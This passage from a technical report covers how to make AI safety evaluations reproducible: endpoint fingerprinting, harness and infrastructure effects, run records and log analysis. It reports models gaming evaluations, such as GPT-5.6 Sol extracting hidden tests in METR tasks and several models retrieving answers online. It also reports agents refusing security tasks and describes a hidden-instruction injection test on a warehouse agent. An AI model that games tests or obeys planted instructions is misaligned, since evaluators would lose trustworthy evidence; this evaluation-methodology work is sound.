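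The provider matters because some resellers may not supply the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 research papers that used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They audited 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, a method of inferring a model's identity from its answers. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the three services. The services' harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's in some tests and nearly twice as high in others. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic and the three services may not be typical, but a safety case should not rely on results from a provider that hides where it sends requests.

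Even a reputable provider may change what it serves, so the evaluator should run a fixed set of check prompts before and after the evaluation. The prompts can be as short as one letter. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" and recorded the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over repeated requests. In laboratory tests, it often detected a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

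Their 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the likeliest token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost tied and the answer alternates between them. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The procedure is as follows:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to record how often each answer appears.
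3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the record.

If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model still gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. If the draws are independent, the probability that all five prompts do so by chance is about 1 in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method doesn't work where the provider hides the reasoning that precedes the answer, because the tester can't see the first token.

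Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long evaluation has about a 7% chance of spanning a change. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days, a much higher rate, but those endpoints came from a list that favoured cheap ones. Neither rate is a good forecast for a particular vendor. In the earlier study, the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked providers about some of the suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details.

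This kind of check can show that something changed but not whether the change affects safety, so the evaluator should add some items from the safety evaluation to it. If a check fails, the evaluator should treat everything since the last successful check as suspect.

### The same name with degraded service

Checks before and after the evaluation can still miss a temporary fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in how the company served its Claude models in August and September 2025.

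From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. An evaluation with 500 requests would have had about 4 misrouted at the initial rate and about 80 at the peak rate. The errors also clustered, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so two teams that both tested "Sonnet 4" could have had quite different shares of misrouted requests.

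Starting on 25 August, a configuration error made some of Anthropic's servers occasionally choose tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The error affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August. An evaluator who ran check prompts on Opus 4.1 only on 24 and 29 August would have found nothing wrong, even if the whole evaluation took place between those dates. Spreading the check prompts through the run is safer.

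The third fault, also from 25 August, came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor. The bug could remove the most likely token from consideration, depending on seemingly unrelated details such as which operations ran beforehand. The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For the same reason, check prompts that measure only whether the final answer is correct could miss such faults. Outsiders cannot verify the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. But evaluators who recorded the model, platform and time of each request can use Anthropic's public incident log (*Model output quality*, 2025) and the dates in the postmortem to work out which of their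 stored runs might be affected.

### Testing whether an interface serves the expected model

Check prompts compare an endpoint with its own past. Whether it served the right model in the first place requires a trusted reference, such as a copy of the weights on the evaluator's own machine. Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2024, turned this comparison into a statistical test. In their basic design it works like this:

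1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia.
2. Collect 10 completions per prompt from the reference model and 10 from the endpoint, with the same settings and at most 50 tokens each.
3. For pairs of completions of the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts within the reference sample (*R*), within the endpoint sample (*E*) and between the two samples (*B*), and compute *D* = *R* + *E* − 2*B*.
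5. Shuffle the completions between the two samples many times and compute *D* again after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* at least as large as the real one, conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference.

Suppose two reference completions match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint completions at 14, and one of each at 9. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both samples came from the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to 0. The shuffling shows how far *D* could get from 0 by chance.

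The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to recognise its own text.) The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. An endpoint that passes may therefore still differ from the reference.

In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and 11 did. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

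A failed test shows that the text differs, but not why. The provider may have substituted a cheaper model, or it may have applied a repetition penalty in good faith without documenting it. Newer work tries to distinguish these cases. *DiFR* (2025) describes one successor, the rank-based uniformity test, which takes one completion per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy. It checks whether the endpoint's completions rank among the local ones as they would if both came from the same model.

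*API-TAIL* goes further by allowing for ordinary differences in settings. It measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts the assumed temperature so that the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the responses that are still extremely surprising. The researchers simulated a provider that secretly answers 10% of 200 requests with another model. When their thresholds allowed for legitimate settings, adapted versions of the 2024 test and the rank-based test never detected the substitution. *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. But in the set-up that imitated ordinary use, it never detected one substitute, an older release of the claimed model from the developer's own platform. These figures come from the company that built the method.

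All three tests need the model's weights as a reference, which outsiders do not have for most frontier models. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller with the developer's official interface, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and reports that it told apart all 630 pairs of models it tested. Small changes to the wording of a prompt rarely affect these choices, so this approach might suit the warehouse agent better than comparing its prose. Neither method can help if the official interface itself is in doubt.

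### Comparing the tested system with the deployed one

Once the team has fully described the tested system, it can compare that description with one of the deployed system. Suppose the warehouse operator runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It tested the model with the 500 orders in May and deployed it in September. All the values below are invented.

| Layer | Tested in May | Deployed in September | Why the evidence still applies, or new test |
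|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash starts 9f3c | Hash starts 9f3c | Same file |
| Precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | New test: rerun the 500 orders at 8-bit |
| Inference software and hardware | Engine 4.1 on one H100 processor | Engine 4.1 on two L40 processors | New test: do the same rerun on the L40s |
| Chat template | Hash starts 77b0 | Hash starts 77b0 | Same file |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Temperature 0, medium effort, limit of 2,000 tokens | Temperature 0, medium effort, limit of 1,000 tokens | The longest stored output had 640 tokens; confirm in the rerun |
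| System prompt | Version 12 | Version 12 | Same text |
| Safeguards | Order-note filter off | Order-note filter on | The filter can reject a note but not alter it, so it should not add failures |
| Scaffold | Version 3.0, no retries | Version 3.0, up to three retries | New test: each retry shows the agent the hidden instruction again |
| Tools | Route cart, open aisle, close aisle | Route cart, open aisle, close aisle | Same code and permissions |
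| Retrieval data | Map of 2 May, 40 aisles | Map of 1 September, 46 aisles | New test: add orders that involve the six new aisles |

The accepted reasons all depend on something the operator can show, such as the length of the stored outputs or the filter's code, so "the change is minor" would not be enough. Each reason applies to only one claim. The filter should not make the agent obey hidden instructions more often, but it might reject genuine orders, so a claim about reliable dispatching would need its own test with the filter on.

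The operator can cover all four new tests with one rerun of the deployed configuration, plus the extra orders. If the agent now reopens the closed aisle 20 times instead of 3, the operator knows that the May result no longer applies but not which change is responsible. To find out, the operator would have to undo the changes one at a time.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that test conditions reflect actual use as far as practical. Some differences are deliberate, such as when a test for dangerous capabilities uses a version that does not refuse requests. In such cases, the last column should explain why the tested system is at least as dangerous as the deployed one.

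With a hosted model, several cells in the table will contain "unknown", and two unknowns don't count as a match. The operator can ask the vendor for the missing details, or run the evaluation through the endpoint that the deployed system uses and repeat the check prompts. The operator also has to update the table when the deployed system changes after release.

### When a snapshot disappears

If a vendor retires a snapshot and nobody else has the weights, outsiders can re-analyse the stored outputs but can't run the system again. If someone then discovers that the 500 order notes all used the same clumsy wording, nobody can test how the old agent would have responded to clearer notes.

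Losing the old snapshot also makes it harder to compare with its replacement. Suppose that the new snapshot reopens the aisle in 9 of 500 orders, but the team has also updated its harness since May. Running both snapshots on the new harness would show whether the model or the harness caused the increase. Once the old snapshot is gone, the team can only run the new snapshot on the old harness, if it kept a working copy.

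A model's retirement is easy to notice if requests start to fail, but with a redirect like Together AI's, requests succeed and the logs record results from another model. Some providers also shut down entirely, as 4 of the 17 shadow services that Zhang and colleagues identified had done by the time they wrote up their study.

A developer can reduce the loss by keeping the weights, but the inference software may not last as long. Of the 200 engines that Pape and colleagues surveyed, 44 had no changes to their main code for six months. A promise to keep weights therefore helps a safety case only if it also covers the software and settings needed to run them and gives outside evaluators some way to use the retired model. An operator that depends on a hosted model should ask for these terms, and for notice of retirement, before signing the contract. When notice arrives, the operator should run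 the old and new snapshots side by side on the same harness while both are available, and store all the outputs.

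## Recording the test harness and each run

A comparison of two snapshots is fair only if both run in the same harness. Many parts of a harness can raise or lower a score, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models. A run record therefore has to identify the harness as exactly as it identifies the system under test.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

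The harnesses differed mainly in what information they retained for the model. The Standard harness kept only the visible notes the model selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The two headline scores also used different reasoning effort levels (maximum for 62.7%, high for 99.9%), so only scores in the same row of this table can be compared fairly.

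| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 on the Provider Adapter. A report that included the reasoning effort but not the harness would omit the more important setting.

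OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness at the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its result.

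ARC Prize calls both set-ups harnesses, although in this report's terms the scaffold manages a model's context. Many harnesses have a built-in scaffold, so evaluators should record these settings wherever they are in the code.

The score a safety case should use depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the higher score matters more, because people who misuse the model can use its developer's memory features too. For a claim about a deployed product, the best harness handles memory as the product does.

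The two scores soon got mixed up. The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% without naming the harness. News coverage then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch story made this comparison. The gain on the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still large, but it is 55 points rather than 92.

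### Tasks, prompts and tools

The version of the task set matters because maintainers find and fix faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. Two SWE-bench Pro scores may not be comparable if someone repaired or removed tasks between the two runs.

An agent can receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes examples from published evaluations. In one, the benchmark instructed agents to abstain when unsure, but the scaffold's prompt contained an incompatible instruction, which lowered their accuracy. In others, adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

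Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves customers simulated by another model. The benchmark can report the share of tasks that an agent solves in five out of five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks made this figure too low by nearly 50% for frontier agents. The simulated customers made some of the mistakes, so the record should also include their model and prompt.

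### Memory, processors and time

A test that requires an agent to write and run programs is harder on a weaker computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of the machine's memory and processors. The software that manages containers has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended value, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. Infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

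Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended values to no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate changed no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

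The test itself became easier above three times the recommended resources. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. With no cap, the success rate was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which crashes the container unless it has plenty of memory. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way.

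The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. On the core test, other Anthropic models showed an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, possibly because responses are slower at busy hours, but it has not measured this formally.

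Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, and set them so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match. For a threshold claim, the direction of the error also matters, because an evaluator who gives a model too little memory may conclude that it lacks a capability it has.

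### Network access and number of attempts

An agent with internet access may look up the answer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, Hamin and Edelman give examples from the centre's own tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online and one in which o3 did. It found none among the other models it checked.

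Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used an agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro. It found that in 63% of the problems Claude Opus 4.8 solved at maximum effort, the model had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor didn't report the effect of each restriction separately.

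Solutions with retrieved fixes made up 63% of the 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14 points. If the whole drop came from those problems, the model could still solve about three quarters of them without help. So a transcript that shows a model looking up an answer doesn't prove that the model couldn't have worked it out itself, which makes such attempts hard to score.

The reported result depends on the number of attempts and how they are combined. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability 0.6 on each independent attempt. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%, which suits a claim about what an attacker could achieve. The chance of five successes is 0.6^5, or 8%, which suits a claim about reliability. Either figure can appear in a report as "performance over five attempts".

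### Scoring, judging and exclusions

Faulty scoring code can cause correct answers to lose marks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on acceptable answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%.

When a judge model scores a run, Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the judge's input, its rubric (the written scoring criteria) and its decision. If the log holds only the decision, readers can't tell whether a surprising failure came from the agent or from a judge that received only half the transcript.

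Exclusion rules state which attempts don't count and how to score the ones that end abnormally. In the warehouse evaluation, the failure rate is about 0.6% if the team counts the four timeouts as passes or leaves them out, and 1.4% if it counts them as failures.

Sometimes a run leaves out whole tasks. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. The 23 missing problems could move the score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many the model would have solved.

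The choice of rule had a far greater effect when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

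| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs therefore gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating also depends on the harness.

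A developer with a danger threshold of 100 hours could have used these runs to place the model above or below it. Teams should therefore write down the exclusion rule before the test. When the result depends heavily on the rule, they should report the result under each plausible rule, as METR did. An older METR guide warns that evaluators who wrongly dismiss real failures as technical glitches will overestimate what a model can do.

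### A minimum run record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends full logs, including task logs, which show the tested model at work, and judge logs, which show the judge scoring it. It also recommends recording the model version, provider, settings and code commit. A commit is a saved state of the code in a version-control system, identified by a hash.

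Evaluation software can collect much of this automatically. Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, writes a log for every evaluation. The table below lists a minimum record for the invented hidden-instruction test, along with each item's place in an Inspect log and what the Network's list covers. The warehouse agent can fail the test by calling the tool that opens an aisle, which scoring code detects, or by telling floor staff in its reply to lift the barrier, which a judge model detects.

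| Item | Warehouse evaluation | Place in an Inspect log | Network's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence item | CL-02, EV-07 | `eval.metadata`, if the team adds them | Not listed |
| Run, date and purpose | RUN-0512-3, 12 May 2026, final test | `eval.run_id`, `eval.created`, `eval.tags` | Purpose of the run and its relation to others |
| System under test | SYS-31; weights hash starts 9f3c; operator's own server | `eval.model`, `eval.model_args`; add the hash to `eval.metadata` | Model version, provider |
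| Generation settings | Temperature 0, medium effort, limit of 2,000 tokens | `plan.config` | Settings |
| Task set | Order notes 1.4, 500 items, hash starts 2b71 | `eval.dataset`, `eval.task_version` | Not listed separately |
| Prompts | Task template 6 | `samples`, under `input` and `messages` | Prompt templates |
| Harness code | Version 2.3, commit a41f0c, no uncommitted changes | `eval.revision`, `eval.packages` | Code commit |
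| Environment | Image hash starts 5e90; 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB limit; no internet | `eval.sandbox` gives the type and configuration file; add the rest to `eval.metadata` | Not listed separately |
| Limits | One attempt per order, ten minutes each | `eval.config` | Settings |
| Scoring rule | Fail if the agent opens the aisle or tells staff to; a timeout counts as a pass | `eval.scorers` | Scoring configuration |
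| Judge model | Snapshot of 10 March 2026, temperature 0, prompt version 4 | `eval.model_roles` or `eval.scorers` | Scoring configuration |
| Exclusions and errors | No exclusions, 4 timeouts | `samples`, under `error` and `limit` | Not listed separately |
| Stored outputs | 500 task logs and 500 judge logs, archive hash starts c8d2 | `samples` | Task logs, judge logs |
| Result | 3 failures in 500: two tool calls, one reply | `results` | Summary statistics, which the Network considers insufficient on their own |
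| Not tested | Better-worded instructions, other languages | `eval.metadata`, if the team adds it | Not listed |

The entries in the Inspect column are field names from its log format, and a team should check them against the version it has installed. The log stores the model name that the evaluator requested and the name returned with each output, but neither name identifies the exact weights as a hash would. The environment needs similar care because a configuration file might specify the image called "latest", which can refer to a different image the following week.

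Evaluators should store the final state of the environment as well as the transcript. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the warehouse, the floor map after each order shows whether the aisle is open, regardless of what the agent wrote.

The evaluation's version number can also show what kind of change the team made. The Network suggests a three-part number. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when the team adds or adjusts something, and the third when it fixes a bug. A bug fix can still alter the score, so the version number doesn't replace the commit hash. For example, if version 2.3.1 of the warehouse harness started counting timeouts as failures, the failure rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.4%, even though only the third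 part of the number had changed.

### Following the chain in both directions

Each record contains the identifiers of the records next to it in the chain. A sceptical insurer can look up claim CL-02 in the safety case's list of claims and find evidence item EV-07. The entry for EV-07 identifies the run and the script that computed the 0.6%. The run record lists the harness commit, the judge and system SYS-31. A comparison table, like the one for May and September in the previous section, connects SYS-31 to the system that dispatches carts today.

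The team can also follow the same links from the bottom up. Suppose that in June an engineer discovers that version 4 of the judge prompt misses Spanish-language instructions to staff. The team searches its run records for that prompt and finds 14 runs, 11 of them for debugging. The other three support evidence items EV-07 and EV-12, which appear under claims CL-02 and CL-05, so those two claims are now in doubt. Because the team stored the agent's replies, it can re-score them with a corrected judge prompt without running the agent again.

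This works only if every identifier refers to something fixed, such as a commit hash rather than the name of a branch, which changes as programmers add to it. If a team later decides that an old run also bears on a new claim, it is better to add that link to the list of evidence than to edit the log, since any edit changes the log's hash and makes it harder to show that nobody altered the results. The claim identifier in the log then records what the run was for when it started.

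The list of evidence should include unfavourable runs. Otherwise, a reader who starts from the claim will reach only the runs the team chose to cite, even if every link works.

### Reading the logs

Stored logs are useful only if somebody reads them. Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR, Princeton, RAND and other organisations have published guidance on how to do this in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They start with the purpose of the analysis, then organise the logs into a database. They look through some of the logs by hand before turning a broad question, such as why an agent failed, into signals that software can detect.

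In their worked example, they ran Cybench's 40 security challenges ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found that the agent had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few more refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner, the guidance's term for any automated method that detects patterns in logs.

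Someone who read only the scores could have mistaken these refusals for a lack of ability, which would pose the same risk to a threshold claim as in the chemical-weapons example.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so Dubois and colleagues suggest which to read first. Attempts that hit a limit or produced tool errors may reveal a broken environment, and successes in suspiciously few steps may reveal a shortcut. They also suggest reading transcripts of tasks that a model solves only sometimes, and of cases where it solves hard tasks but not easier ones.

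Raw tool outputs are also worth recording. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, researchers discovered only later that some error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from the path that it was in a test. A log of only the model's messages would have omitted this evidence.

Preparing the database can introduce errors too. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, and they say the right treatment of incomplete data depends on the purpose. Removing a run is sensible if a server crash ended it, but removing incomplete runs would bias the result if runs tended to end early on the hardest tasks. For safety evidence, the record should give the number of runs removed and the reason for each.

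The purpose of the search also affects how thorough it must be. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, so people can easily check each alarm by hand, and the scanner should raise false alarms rather than miss a real case. A scanner that estimates how often an agent cheats has to keep both kinds of error low, because both distort the estimated rate.

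A scanner that uses a language model is a kind of judge, so the record should include its model and prompt versions. The Network recommends checking the scanner's verdicts against human labels on a representative sample. NIST encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed transcripts when they report results for agents. A finding of no cheating means little unless readers know whether the evaluators read ten transcripts or scanned all of them.

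### Scoring how complete a record is

A team could also measure whether its records are complete enough. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes such a measure, which he calls reconstructability. It concerns whether the stored evidence is sufficient to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about. His software checks a trace (the record of an agent's run) for twelve kinds of evidence:

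- the purpose of the evaluation and the release decision it informs
- the scope of the tasks and data
- the exact model version
- the prompt, scaffold and agent policy
- the tools, sandbox and network permissions
- the raw messages, events and tool calls
- the identity of the scorer or monitor
- retries, errors and timeouts
- the transcript and a replay handle, meaning a reference that leads back to the run
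- notes on the policy in force and on replaying the run under changed conditions
- checks for leaked answers and cheating
- the remaining uncertainty and what the result is not sufficient for

Each field earns 1 point if the evidence is present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing. The score is the total divided by twelve. Solozobov scored four inputs.

| Input | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
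|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trace of a coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public trace of a web-research agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Inspect log of a run with a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Artificial example built for the software | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

Traces with the same score can differ in important ways. Both public traces score 0.458, but the coding trace does not identify a scorer, while the web-research trace does but lacks complete raw messages. Solozobov's full design therefore uses the lowest score among the properties that a claim depends on, though the current software does not yet implement this. A trace with no monitor record would then score 0 for a claim about monitoring, however good the rest of it is.

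He also examined whether anyone could replay a decision with one condition changed, for example with the monitor seeing the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. None of the traces met the preconditions for this. All three real inputs only partly identified the model's exact version and lacked the notes needed for a replay.

This finding is less striking because even a perfect trace could not have passed in full. The software checks only some of the six preconditions in Solozobov's design and never awards more than half a point for the replay notes. The incomplete model versions are more informative, because the software does allow a trace to earn that point.

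The study also has more basic limits. Solozobov, the sole author, chose the required fields himself, and nobody has tested whether independent assessors would agree with his choices. Four inputs are too few to generalize to other evaluations, and the artificial one scored highest. Inspect is the only real harness he tested. Two of the twelve fields can earn points for text that the operator or the software adds during scoring, so the score can overstate what the trace itself contains.

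Solozobov acknowledges most of this and notes that the people who donated the public traces never intended them as evidence for a release. For now, his twelve fields are more useful as a checklist than as a score. The "not tested" row in the warehouse record corresponds to his last field, which a team can fill in with one sentence.

### Common failures

Teams often delete the logs to save space and keep only a spreadsheet of scores. Nobody can use a spreadsheet entry of "0.6%" to discover that the run had four timeouts, re-score the replies with a corrected judge, or search for cheating. If storage is expensive, it makes sense to delete debugging logs first and keep every log that supports a cited result.

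Anyone using the logs needs to know what kind of run produced each one. An evaluation normally begins with small trial runs, and the Network recommends tagging each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Suppose the warehouse team tried its harness on 50 orders with the hidden instructions switched off, to check that the carts moved. A colleague who finds the log a month later may mistake the absence of failures for safety evidence.

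Uncommitted code is harder to spot because the record looks complete. If an engineer changes the timeout rule and runs the evaluation without first committing the change, the log contains a valid commit hash, but for code that did not produce the result. The simplest remedy is to have the harness block final tests while there are uncommitted changes.

An unpinned judge model can make an unchanged agent look worse or better. Suppose the record identified the judge only by an alias, and in July the vendor pointed that alias at a newer snapshot that also fails replies for merely mentioning that staff could open the aisle. A repeat of the test gives 8 failures instead of 3, and the team starts looking for a fault in the agent. If re-scoring the stored replies from May with the new judge also gives 8 failures, the change of judge explains the difference.

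Pinning a snapshot of the judge model doesn't help once the vendor withdraws it. A team should keep a sample of human-labelled replies, including plenty of borderline ones, and test any replacement judge on them before relying on it. An open-weight judge on the team's own server avoids forced changes, though it may be less accurate than the best hosted model.

The remaining failure is to run the evaluation several times and report only the best result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will average about 1.7 points above the true mean.

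The distortion can be worse when failures are rare. If the warehouse agent's true failure rate is 0.6%, a run of 500 independent orders has about a 20% chance of producing at most one failure. With five such runs, the chance that at least one has so few failures is about 67%. A team that can choose which run to report can therefore often claim a failure rate of 0.2% or less without changing the agent. To prevent this, the team should tag the final test before it starts, keep the logs of every run with the same configuration, and report the number of those runs.

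## Measuring how much results vary from run to run

Suppose the warehouse team repeats its hidden-instruction test in June, and the agent reopens the closed aisle in 6 of 500 orders instead of 3. Before looking for a fault, the team needs to know how much this count varies when nobody has changed anything. The most direct way to find out is to run the test several times, but Bjarnason and colleagues note that most researchers run an agent only once per task.

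### Why the same request can get different answers

The inference engine draws each token from the model's probabilities using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value (the seed) into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. At temperature 0, the engine takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random.

A fixed seed or a temperature of 0 should therefore make every run identical. In practice, neither guarantees it, because the probabilities themselves can change slightly between runs. This happens because of rounding. Computers store these numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits:

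- (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230, because the computer rounds 1,234 to 1,230 both times.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240, because the computer rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. The article also includes a short program that adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact answer is always 0, but the program produces 102 different results, all of them tiny.

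A model's probabilities depend on many such sums. A small error in them usually changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the same question at temperature 0. Where the answers first differ, one run gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore chose different words, and all the text that followed depended on that choice.

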